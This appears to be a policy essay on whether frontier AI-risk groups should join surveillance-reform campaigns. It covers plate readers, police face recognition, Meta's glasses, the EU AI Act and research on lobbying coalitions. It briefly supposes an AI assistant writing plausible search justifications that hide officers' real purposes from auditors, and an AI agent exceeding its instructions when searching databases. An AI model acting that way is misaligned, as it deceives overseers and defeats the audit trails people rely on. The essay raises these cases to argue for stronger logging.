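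In May 2026 EFF published a second analysis, which covered more mundane uses. School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches in 15 months, over half of their total, to check whether students lived in the district. EFF also found 26 agencies that had used the system because of noise complaints.

This research did not need advanced AI, since anyone can search a spreadsheet for the word "protest". Getting the logs and finding out what the entries meant was harder. For one search, an officer in Davidson, North Carolina, typed "Employment Background", but the police chief told EFF that it concerned a possible violation of a protective order. A language model that sorted the entries by their wording would probably have counted the search as a check on a job applicant.

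Many local governments have since dropped Flock. EFF counted at least 23 that ended or rejected Flock programs in 2025. By October 22, 2026, the Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, had listed 284 that had canceled plate-reader contracts since the start of 2025. Its list excludes places that only paused their cameras or switched to another supplier.

EFF deserves some of the credit, but probably less than it claims. It names Austin, Texas, among the cities that dropped Flock after local campaigns "centered on our research", including its research on protests. But Austin let its contract lapse on July 1, 2025, about four months before EFF published the protest analysis. More than 30 community groups had opposed renewal, and a city audit had just found that over 20 percent of the police department's searches lacked proper documentation, as EFF reported at the time. The City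 of Mountain View, California, says its police discovered through their own audit that federal and state agencies had accessed the city's data against its rules.

The largest wave of cancellations came in August 2026, when more than 90 cities and counties ended contracts, according to a count by the digital-rights group Secure Justice in The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. That month, The Washington Post reported that more than 50 officers had been accused of, charged with or convicted of misusing plate readers. At the end of the month, the Republican governor of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and Florida barred plate readers from state highways. EFF's work helped create the distrust behind these decisions, as did the work of journalists, auditors and prosecutors.

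EFF's effect is easier to trace in Illinois. According to EFF, the Illinois secretary of state began an audit after EFF's research showed that US Customs and Border Protection could access Illinois data in violation of state law. In November 2025, EFF and the ACLU of Northern California sued San Jose over warrantless searches.

Each cancellation may make the next one easier. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the city would not renew because Flock was "less useful" now that other local governments had left. Early campaigns in a few cities may therefore have achieved more than was apparent at the time. That would mean increasing returns, whereas the case for prioritizing neglected causes relies on diminishing returns.

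The totals overstate what some cancellations achieve. Santa Cruz, California, ended its contract in January 2026 but did not rule out a replacement, according to Santa Cruz Local (2026). *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some police departments have had to unplug or remove cameras themselves because Flock ignored requests to take them down.

If the cameras help solve crimes, canceling them may also leave more crimes unsolved. Fortune (2026) reports Flock's claim that its cameras helped close about a million investigations and find about 10,000 missing people in a year. The company has not shown how many of those cases police would have solved anyway. It has also made concessions, cutting the default storage period from 30 days to seven and requiring a case code for each search. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that some cities, such as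 Dunwoody, Georgia, have kept their cameras.

Concern about AI seems to have played little part in these decisions. Of the nearly 90 most recent cancellations on the Institute for Justice's list, only the one in Avon, Colorado, was attributed partly to AI. The reasons listed for the others are mostly privacy, misuse, cost, data security or pressure from residents. The list summarizes each cancellation in one sentence and may omit some reasons, but nothing in it suggests that councils needed advice from an expert on frontier models before deciding.

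### New York's police and face recognition

Amnesty International's Ban the Scan campaign against face recognition took much longer to get its evidence. In September 2020, Amnesty asked the New York Police Department (NYPD) for records of how it had watched that year's Black Lives Matter protests. After the department refused, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a local privacy group, sued on Amnesty's behalf with the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In 2022, a court ordered the police to hand over more than 2,700 records.

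The two groups published their findings in November 2025 in Amnesty International's *USA* (2025). Police had used face recognition on two men at a New Year's Eve celebration after someone reported that they were not dancing and that one had spoken a Middle Eastern language. They had also used it to identify two singers because of the content of their music video. The NYPD had spent more than $5 million on the technology in 2019 and 2020, and had stopped tracking its accuracy in 2015 after finding the error rate too high.

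The campaign has been more successful at exposing these practices than at ending them. When the findings came out, most city council members had sponsored two measures against face recognition, but the coalition was still asking the council to pass them.

The campaign took five years and needed litigators and a local partner. A frontier-risk group that expects AI to transform the world within a few years might reasonably be unwilling to wait that long. Its researchers could help measure error rates, but the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests face-recognition software and found racial differences in accuracy in 2019. The New York campaigners lacked the police department's own records, and they needed lawyers to get them.

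### Meta's glasses

In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses. The feature, called Name Tag internally, could identify either the wearer's existing contacts or anyone with a public Meta account, according to Particle.news' *75 Groups Urge Meta to Scrap Facial Recognition Plan*. EPIC (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state enforcers to investigate on the day the story broke.

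On March 31, a coalition of 64 groups wrote to Congress, regulators and the companies, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Over 60 Civil Society Groups Oppose Meta’s Plan to Integrate Facial Recognition* (2026). On April 13, the ACLU (2026) and 74 other organizations wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked Meta to abandon the feature, disclose any talks with immigration agencies about the glasses, and stop opposing laws that require consent for collecting biometric data, such as measurements of a face.

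No frontier-risk group signed the ACLU's letter. Eleven of the 75 signers are the ACLU or its state affiliates. Others include teachers' unions, LGBTQ organizations and coalitions against domestic violence, whose knowledge of how abusers track people is directly relevant to a device that could tell a stalker someone's name. EPIC, Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America supported both letters, so the established groups were already repeating some of their own work.

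Meta answered that the glasses did not currently include face recognition and that it would be "thoughtful" about any release, but it did not promise to drop the idea.

According to Biometric Update, Meta planned in an internal document to launch the feature while likely critics had "their resources focused on other concerns". If these groups really are overstretched, a frontier-risk group could free some of their time by taking on other work, such as analyzing AI provisions in federal bills, whereas adding a 76th signature would not have freed any.

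### Solidarity Over Surveillance

The media-policy group Free Press and the Disinfo Defense League started a broader campaign on May 28, 2026. Free Press' *Dozens of Civil-Rights and Civil-Liberties Groups Launch 'Solidarity Over Surveillance'* (2026) lists 25 organizations, including the NAACP, GLAAD, UnidosUS and Reporters Without Borders, and none of the 25 is a frontier-risk group.

Free Press' *As Surveillance Ramps Up, a New Campaign Amplifies Ways to Fight Back* describes a campaign to stop data brokers from selling personal data to police and to teach people to use open-records laws to find out which surveillance companies work with their local governments. Much of the program consists of webinars, training in protesters' rights, and neighborhood events where people learn to secure their phones. The organizers also planned roundtables with lawmakers. The piece reports no change in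 law or policy resulting from the campaign so far.

Teaching people in their own neighborhoods requires trust and local contacts, which a policy group in Washington usually lacks. The campaign also opposes building some data centers. That position would be awkward for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants faster permits for data centers, though groups that want to slow AI development might agree with it.

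### Where knowledge of newer AI could help

Knowledge of frontier models is more relevant to the glasses than to the plate readers. In 2024, two Harvard students paired Meta's existing glasses with a commercial face-recognition tool and identified strangers on the Boston subway. The ACLU and its allies warned that users could then find a stranger's address, workplace, income and habits. A frontier-risk group could test this with volunteers, measuring how much a current AI system finds in one minute from a name and photo and how often it describes the wrong person. State legislators might find such figures more useful than another general warning.

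AI could also make police searches harder to audit. EFF's findings depended on officers typing candid reasons such as "protest". If an AI assistant wrote the reasons instead, it might produce a plausible sentence about a criminal investigation every time, and auditors would lose this evidence. A city could require the log to keep the officer's original instruction and everything the assistant searched for. AI researchers could help write that rule and check that the software follows it.

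These short, specific jobs do not justify opening a local program on surveillance. Most councils don't yet face the second problem. A group that wants to help a city decide on its contract this month would do better to pay for a records request or help residents organize.

### Two campaigns on the EU AI Act

In Europe, frontier-risk and digital-rights groups both worked on the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The draft banned some police use of live face recognition in public places, with exceptions. It barely covered general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots that people can use for many tasks.

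Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that includes the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), wanted a complete ban on identifying people at a distance in public. ARTICLE 19 (2022) and 52 other organizations set out the coalition's demands in a letter to the European Parliament in May 2022. The organizations asked for a ban without exceptions that would cover companies as well as police, and searches of recorded footage as well as live scanning. People could still unlock their phones with their faces. The Future of Life Institute did not sign the letter.

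The Future of Life Institute concentrated on general-purpose AI, which is the first of the ten topics in its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022). Biometrics is not among the ten. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) asked for outside assessments of general-purpose systems, checks on the customers who use them, and a new EU office to coordinate enforcement. They mentioned biometric identification only to ask that general-purpose systems get the kind of outside assessment already planned for live face recognition.

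Both campaigns got part of what they wanted.

| | Biometric surveillance | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Ban all remote identification in public | Put binding duties on developers |
| Final Act, 2024 | Bans live identification by police, with wide exceptions | Requires documentation from most developers, and risk testing for the most powerful models |
| Missing from the Act | A ban on searching recorded footage | Compulsory outside assessment and customer checks |
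| Change in 2026 | Many remaining safeguards delayed to December 2027 | Enforcement began in August |

The exceptions let police use live identification to look for kidnapping victims, prevent an imminent attack or find suspects in serious crimes, usually after a judge or independent authority approves. In June 2023, the Parliament had voted for a full ban on live identification. Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* attributes that vote to years of work by the 80 groups in Reclaim Your Face. National governments got the exceptions restored in December. The final law also forbids building face-recognition databases from online images, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*.

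In Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance*, EDRi's Ella Jakubowska called the bans in the EU's AI Act "full of holes". For example, police and border agencies may still use software that supposedly reads people's emotions. Jakubowska also found reasons for hope, since campaigners can try to keep the Act's exceptions out of national laws, and the EU has accepted that some uses of AI are harmful enough to ban outright.

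The institute's influence on the general-purpose rules is hard to separate from other causes. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) acknowledges that EU governments had put an article on general-purpose AI into a draft before the institute published its 2022 papers. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 then made the subject hard to avoid. The EU would probably have regulated general-purpose AI without the institute, but perhaps later or with weaker duties.

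In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed many of the Act's requirements. Rules for high-risk biometric systems, due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. These rules include safeguards for police searches of recorded footage, which were already the weaker part of the biometric compromise, and the delay weakens them further. The ban on live identification, which took effect in February 2025, remains in force.

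The rules on general-purpose AI fared better. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU gained the power to enforce them in August 2026 and that the Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, which supervises these models. From December 2, 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

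### Whether the European division of labor worked

The two sides were less separate than their main demands suggest. The Future of Life Institute had already endorsed the coalition's central demand in November 2021, when it signed Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), a statement by more than 100 organizations that EDRi and nine others had drafted. The statement asked for much the same ban on remote identification as the May 2022 letter, without exceptions.

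Digital-rights groups in turn supported the Future of Life Institute's effort to regulate general-purpose AI. In June 2022, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a partner in Reclaim Your Face, and the institute's Risto Uuk co-wrote *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, which argued for such regulation. That October, EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom supported the institute's letter on the subject, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). AlgorithmWatch, another Reclaim Your Face partner, helped organize a 2023 workshop that produced its own recommendations, which AlgorithmWatch published as *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023).

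This arrangement was mostly efficient. Each side did detailed work on the subject it knew best and, with little effort, added its name in support of the other's work. If the institute had moved its policy staff to face recognition, it would have joined about 80 groups that already had evidence of police misuse, and left general-purpose AI with even fewer early specialists.

Specialization works less well when lawmakers can trade one subject for the other. Negotiators settled the rules on face recognition and on AI models in the same three-day session in December 2023, while governments pressed for police exceptions. Members of the Parliament might have accepted a weaker ban on face recognition in return for stronger rules on AI models, or the reverse, but it is not known whether they did. Campaigners could have reduced the risk by jointly telling negotiators not to trade one for the other.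 A letter organized by Avaaz during the final talks came close to doing this. The Future of Life Institute and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe both signed it, urging negotiators to protect human rights and not to rely on voluntary codes for general-purpose AI.

The larger missed opportunity may be the scope of the biometric ban. The ban applies to physical and behavioral characteristics, such as a face or a way of walking, and only in public places. It does not cover license plates, and it probably does not cover AI systems that work out who wrote an anonymous post, which Lermen and colleagues showed in 2026 was possible. In 2023 there was little evidence to support a rule against all methods of mass identification, so it would be unfair to blame either side for not proposing one.

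That evidence now exists, and the European Commission must consider every year whether the Act's list of bans needs changing. Lawmakers showed in the Omnibus that they are willing to add to it. A frontier-risk group could extend the tests beyond writing to travel records and photographs, and give the results to EDRi's lawyers before the next review.

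## Whether frontier-risk groups bring new supporters

Frontier-risk and digital-rights groups endorsed each other's demands on the EU's AI Act but did most of their detailed work separately. Such endorsements take little effort, and they may sway lawmakers who take more notice when dissimilar groups agree. A frontier-risk group that joins a surveillance campaign might also bring in people whom privacy groups rarely reach.

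### What studies of lobbying coalitions found

In *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), Robin Phinney studies advocates for the poor in the years before the 1996 US welfare reform and argues that they made up for their lack of money by lobbying with diverse partners. Such partners can pool their contacts and skills. Lawmakers may also take their agreement as a sign that a proposal has broad appeal, because groups that differ find it hard to agree.

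Other researchers have looked for this effect in larger samples. Geoff Lorenz examined more than 4,700 bills from 2005 to 2014 and describes the results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) covers 122 coalitions that lobbied on 50 issues in five European countries. Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) covers comments that organizations cosigned on nearly 350 draft rules from US federal agencies.

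| Study | Measure of success | Linked to more success | Not linked to more success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | A committee took up the bill | Support from many kinds of interest, especially under divided government | Large coalitions; campaign contributions |
| Junk | The coalition got the policy it wanted | Diversity, on issues that drew many lobbyists | Diversity, on issues that drew few lobbyists, where it went with less success |
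| Dwidar | The final rule shared wording with the comment | Different types of organization, such as a business and an advocacy group | Groups from both political sides; business members |

Dwidar used plagiarism-detection software to find the shared wording, because agencies often copy a recommendation word for word. In an interview with the political scientist Matt Grossmann, Dwidar called the effect of organizational diversity "really striking".

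California's legislative records suggest a more modest effect. Committee staff list the groups that write in for or against each bill. Across 33,176 bills from 1997 to 2018, each extra supporter above the average was associated with 1 to 3 percent higher odds of passage. The odds were 20 to 25 percent higher for bills backed by a coalition spread evenly over many types of group than for bills backed by only one type. That difference would raise a bill's chance of passing from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

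A few newcomers hardly change diversity on the index behind these figures:

diversity = 1 − the sum of each type's squared share of the coalition

If 130 groups sign a letter and are split equally among five types, the coalition's diversity score is 0.80. Adding three groups of a sixth type raises it to 0.81. By the California estimate, that increase would raise a 50% chance of passage by less than 0.05 percentage points. This figure excludes any benefit from simply having three more signers, but adding signers helped less in coalitions that were already both large and diverse.

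Lorenz instead counted how many kinds of interest groups supported a bill. On that measure, only the first group from each field counts. Frontier-risk groups would count as a new field only if lawmakers saw them as different from the AI organizations already in the coalition. The AI Now Institute and the Center for AI and Digital Policy had both signed the March letter on Section 702.

Diverse support may soon matter more, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and will share power with President Trump from January 2027. Lorenz found that diverse support helped more under divided government, when a bill has to satisfy a wider range of people. But Lorenz studied which bills committees take up, and committees have to deal with Section 702 because it is expiring. The finding is more relevant to a separate bill against government purchases of data, which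 a committee could ignore.

Junk's results suggest that the same partners could help one campaign and hinder another. Section 702 drew many lobbyists, so a diverse coalition should have had an advantage there. The surveillance clause in the defense bill drew very few. Junk suggests that members of a diverse coalition have less reason to overcome their differences when they face little outside pressure, so a short memo from a privacy lawyer and an AI researcher might have worked better for that clause than a broad coalition. Dwidar found that coalitions in general had more influence over rules that attracted little attention.

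Dwidar's finding about political balance may not apply to Congress. Agency officials can adopt a good technical suggestion without bipartisan support, but a warrant requirement needs votes from both parties.

A history of cooperation also seems to matter. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) found that organizational diversity and financial capacity predicted influence, but joining a coalition did not by itself. Dwidar later observed about 1,700 coalitions over seven years for a book introduced in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*. The successful ones had members from different backgrounds and a structure that helped them learn and adapt. In California, organizations representing racial minorities gained less than others from large, diverse coalitions, but this disadvantage disappeared when the members had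 often lobbied together before.

Frontier-risk groups have little shared history with the ACLU or EPIC. Several years of joint work on AI and surveillance might build one, but signing a single letter does not.

### Why a popular cause can look like a strong coalition

None of these studies can fully separate a coalition's influence from the appeal of what it wants. Suppose there are 100 popular bills and 100 unpopular ones, and that popular bills pass 60 percent of the time and unpopular ones 20 percent. If diverse coalitions support 80 of the popular bills and 20 of the unpopular ones without changing any votes, bills with diverse support would still pass 52 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the rest.

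The opposite error is also possible. Organizers may recruit widely because a bill is in trouble, which would make diverse coalitions look weaker than they are. Researchers can adjust for a bill's subject and its sponsor's party, but they have no good measure of how attractive the bill was before anyone lobbied for it.

Two California bills on police use of force show why it is hard to tell whether a broader coalition helps a bill pass. One failed with 66 supporting organizations of six types, and the other passed with more than 200 organizations of eight types. The larger coalition may have persuaded legislators, or it may have formed because the bill's terms were easier to accept.

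Dwidar's measure avoids some of these problems because it traces particular wording. Groups could have quoted the draft rule in their comments, which would create matches without any influence, so Dwidar removed such quotations by hand from one year's comments (about 225). The results barely changed. But agency staff may already have been planning to use the wording that a coalition recommended.

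An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could show congressional staff the same summary of a surveillance bill with different lists of supporters and ask how they would advise their member. If adding AI safety organizations to a list that already included the ACLU and Americans for Prosperity didn't change the staff's advice, the AI safety organizations could spend their time on something other than endorsements.

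### Which audiences surveillance reform lacks

Surveillance reform has had libertarian and conservative allies for years, including Americans for Prosperity and Senator Mike Lee, so the campaign could already reach Republicans who distrust government.

Republicans who distrust AI companies may be a different audience. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* describes how Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn became the public faces of opposition to a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to remove from a bill in 2025. Some leaders of that fight may be more concerned about powerful technology companies than about the Fourth Amendment. A frontier-risk group could check which of the lawmakers among them also opposed a warrant requirement. Privacy groups' usual arguments have presumably failed with those lawmakers, who might be more receptive to concerns about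 AI companies selling surveillance tools.

Surveillance campaigns probably also have few supporters who build or test advanced AI models. Frontier-risk groups can reach these researchers through programs such as MATS. The campaigns need less help reaching technology workers in general, since EFF has worked with programmers and security experts for decades. The OpenAI and Google employees who supported Anthropic in court seem to have organized themselves without a frontier-risk group.

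National-security officials may be the campaigns' scarcest supporters. The heads of the intelligence agencies want Congress to restore Section 702, and a senator who worries about terrorism may trust the agency heads over the ACLU. A former official who had used Section 702 and thought warrants were workable could answer the agency heads from experience. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network both held senior defense posts and probably know former officials like this. Carson and Beall have used their standing mainly to argue for human control of weapons. Some of the former officials who agree with them about weapons may also support warrantless searches.

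Whether frontier-risk groups bring in faith groups is harder to judge. Theologians filed a brief for Anthropic, and Encode's coalition on AI includes family-first conservatives, some of whom may have religious ties. But there is no public sign that a frontier-risk group has brought churches into a surveillance campaign. Encode could try to recruit them, because parents who worry about the information chatbots collect from their children might also object when the government buys it.

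### What the public worries about

ARI's 2026 poll found strong public concern about government use of AI for surveillance. In announcing the Senate's draft defense bill, Rocco reports that 75 percent of Americans want meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force, but gives no figure for surveillance. Like the polls Demand Progress cited in March, ARI's poll is evidence that the public sympathizes with reform, but it doesn't identify a new group of supporters.

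Frontier-risk groups' main concern, existential risk, is much less popular. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which it ranked last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance all ranked relatively high. Many people may still care about a worry that ranks last, and answers depend on which worries the pollster lists. Still, the order suggests that surveillance is more likely to win supporters for frontier-risk groups than those groups are to win supporters for surveillance campaigns.

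Protest turnout also suggests that frontier-risk groups would add few new supporters. Transformer reported that Stop the AI Race, a March 2026 protest in San Francisco, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Demand Progress and the ACLU can already reach far more.

Women could be an exception. Transformer reports that women in Seismic's research were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, although few women work in AI safety. A group that reached women worried about deepfakes or stalking might find people who had never joined a privacy campaign. But domestic violence organizations already work with the ACLU on Meta's glasses, and they know those women's problems much better.

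### The dispute over broad coalitions

People in AI safety disagree about whether to build a larger movement or stay focused, and surveillance is one of the issues that divide them. Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the political advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins constituencies with power of their own. He expects the important protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, because the people most harmed by a problem will fight hardest.

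John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks the movement has to "take side roads" to reach its goal. He wants it to approach everyone who is worried about AI, including parents and people who live near data centers.

This argument is stronger for what frontier-risk groups would gain from a surveillance campaign than for what they would add to it. Organizations already represent immigrants, protesters and drivers whom police track with license-plate readers. A frontier-risk group that recruits the same people through those organizations adds few supporters to the campaign.

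Leicht opposes building a popular movement for AI safety because the most useful AI policies change as the technology does, while people who join a movement commit to particular demands. If a movement had formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, its main demand would now be unworkable. Its members would also have no visible sign that the risk of extinction was falling. Leicht expects more popular causes, such as general hostility to technology companies, to take over such a movement. Opponents could also dismiss genuine public support as manufactured by wealthy donors, and one extreme act could discredit AI safety experts.

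Sherman's experience gives some support to that last fear. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the work down.

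Most of Leicht's objections apply less strongly to surveillance campaigns. Reformers have wanted a warrant requirement for years, and they can measure progress by counting FBI searches or canceled camera contracts. Experienced organizations run the campaigns, so a newcomer is unlikely to take them over. Leicht also favors narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency. He praises Encode for pairing its youth advocacy with legislation against child sexual abuse material. A small project on AI surveillance with a few privacy lawyers would fit that advice.

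Leicht's warning about money does apply. He reports that senior officials in the Trump administration watch where AI safety funding goes and readily dismiss advocates they can link to its major funders. If a frontier-risk funder paid for a large part of the Section 702 campaign, supporters of the program could describe a decades-old civil-liberties cause as an effective-altruist project. The campaign might then lose conservative allies whom the money could not replace.

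Both sides of the dispute draw lessons from the climate movement. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, credits the climate movement's success to many kinds of groups using different tactics toward one goal. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Rogers wonders whether people with such varied worries about AI could agree on a goal. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, welcomes anyone who supports its proposals but wants to avoid a partisan split like the one over US climate policy.

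Surveillance reformers already have the shared goal that Rogers considers necessary, as long as they define it narrowly. EFF and a frontier-risk group can both support warrant requirements, even though EFF opposes limits on which AI models companies may release. A single movement for everything either group wants from AI policy would probably split over that disagreement.

### Whether surveillance is a second cause

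*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* describes a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth, but keeps posting opinions on zoning between interviews about it. People would start to wonder whether the asteroid was real.

The essayist accepts that AI safety is political and that its advocates have to argue about computing power, licenses and treaties. But the essayist objects to "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration, feminism, housing or the Middle East, because each opinion drives away some potential supporters and gains nothing in return. The essayist therefore recommends that AI safety organizations take no official position on unrelated subjects and seek allies in both parties.

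Surveillance appears on neither list. The essay's rule is that a group should do only the politics necessary for its central aims, which include keeping humanity from being "fully disempowered". Surveillance could help a few people take lasting control of a country, and a commenter on the essay noted that many in AI safety trace such problems to a common root cause. But elections, courts and a free press also affect who holds power, so if a frontier-risk group may work on anything that limits a government, the rule excludes almost nothing.

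A better test is whether advanced AI changes the problem and whether the group's work addresses that change. A requirement that AI agents keep complete logs when they search intelligence databases easily meets this test, because the logs could reveal both illegal spying and an AI system that had exceeded its instructions. School police using license plates to check where students live is a serious matter for the families involved, but a group concerned with catastrophe would be taking on a second cause if it worked on that.

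A warrant requirement for Section 702 falls in between, because the problem it addresses existed long before language models, but AI makes the collected messages much easier to use. A group that believes this could help someone seize lasting power has a reason to sign a letter supporting the requirement. Before doing much more, it would need evidence that the requirement would reduce that danger.

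Working on surveillance also carries a different political risk from the one in the essay. Reform has support from both parties, so a group that endorses it is not obviously taking a partisan side. But the group would be opposing Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, who backed the long-term renewal deal. A group that wants the intelligence committees to protect AI companies from foreign spies may need the two senators' help, and it could lose more goodwill with them than with the public.

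### Distrust over monitoring

Some proposals to prevent catastrophe would increase monitoring, so civil libertarians may reasonably wonder whether a frontier-risk group will stay on their side. The best-known example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom suggests that some future technology could let a few people cause mass destruction so easily that civilization would probably not survive without far more effective policing and global cooperation. In the extreme case, preventing every attack might require watching nearly everyone. Bostrom explores this possibility but does not recommend that governments begin such surveillance now.

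More recent proposals would track the computer chips companies use to train advanced AI. *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, attacks a 2024 draft bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group with ties to effective altruism. The bill would have made it a crime to buy, sell or give away even one covered chip without filing a form. Open-source AI projects would have had to verify and track the identity of every user. The bill had no sponsor in Congress when the article was published.

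The two requirements affect privacy very differently. A registry of large chip purchases mostly reveals what companies are building, though one that includes single chips could also list students and hobbyists. A record of everyone who uses an open-source model is closer to the surveillance that EFF and the ACLU oppose. The three frontier-risk groups that signed the March letter did not write this bill, but a skeptical libertarian may not distinguish among AI safety organizations. So far, such distrust has not kept the three groups out of coalitions.

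AlgorithmWatch, a European digital-rights group, takes long-term AI risks seriously but rejects a focus on hypothetical superintelligence. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), which sets out this position, criticizes arguments that treat superintelligence as inevitable, attach precise numbers to guesses about it, and multiply small probabilities by enormous numbers of future people. It also objects to the money and political access that effective altruism has gained, and names the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy among the movement's influential organizations.

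Surveillance illustrates their objection to this arithmetic. Suppose a monitoring program reduces the risk of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the program saves 8,000 lives on average. Counting a trillion future people as well raises the figure to about a million, which would outweigh almost any harm to privacy. Someone who treats privacy as a right would not accept that trade, however many future people the calculation includes.

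The same arithmetic can also count against the program. If monitoring raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship even slightly, the harm to future people may exceed the benefit. Loi and colleagues argue that human rights violations could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats, and that longtermists give this danger too little attention. A frontier-risk group that accepted this argument would have its own reason to oppose mass surveillance.

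Loi and colleagues write that genuine dialogue "remains impossible" while longtermist methods dominate. AlgorithmWatch's own record is more encouraging. It helped organize the 2023 workshop on general-purpose AI, and both it and the Future of Life Institute wanted such AI regulated. Groups can cooperate on a shared demand without agreeing on moral philosophy. The disagreement will matter more when a proposal would reduce the risk of catastrophe by expanding surveillance.

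Technology can ease some of these conflicts. Garfinkel suggested cryptographic methods that let investigators find one suspicious match without seeing everyone else's records. In principle, similar methods could let a data center prove that it had stayed under a limit on computing power without revealing its customers' data. Regulators could also set the threshold high enough to exclude individuals and small laboratories, since training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips.

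Cryptography does not limit what the government is allowed to search for. Officials could use a method that reveals very little about everyone else to find each person who had asked a chatbot about an abortion or a protest. They could also begin with searches about biological weapons and later add ordinary crimes. Civil libertarians will want legal limits on the purpose of even these searches, and independent checks on those limits.

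Chatbot conversations may be the hardest issue for an alliance to agree on. If an AI company's software flagged a user for asking detailed questions about growing a dangerous virus, many people in AI safety would want the company to warn the authorities quickly. A privacy lawyer would ask how often such flags are wrong and whether police could obtain the whole conversation without a judge's approval. Both sides might agree that the company should be free to refuse to answer and that police should need a warrant for the records except in a defined emergency. The reform bill already includes a warrant rule for what people type into chatbots, so a frontier-risk group could publish its position on that rule before proposing to work with the ACLU.
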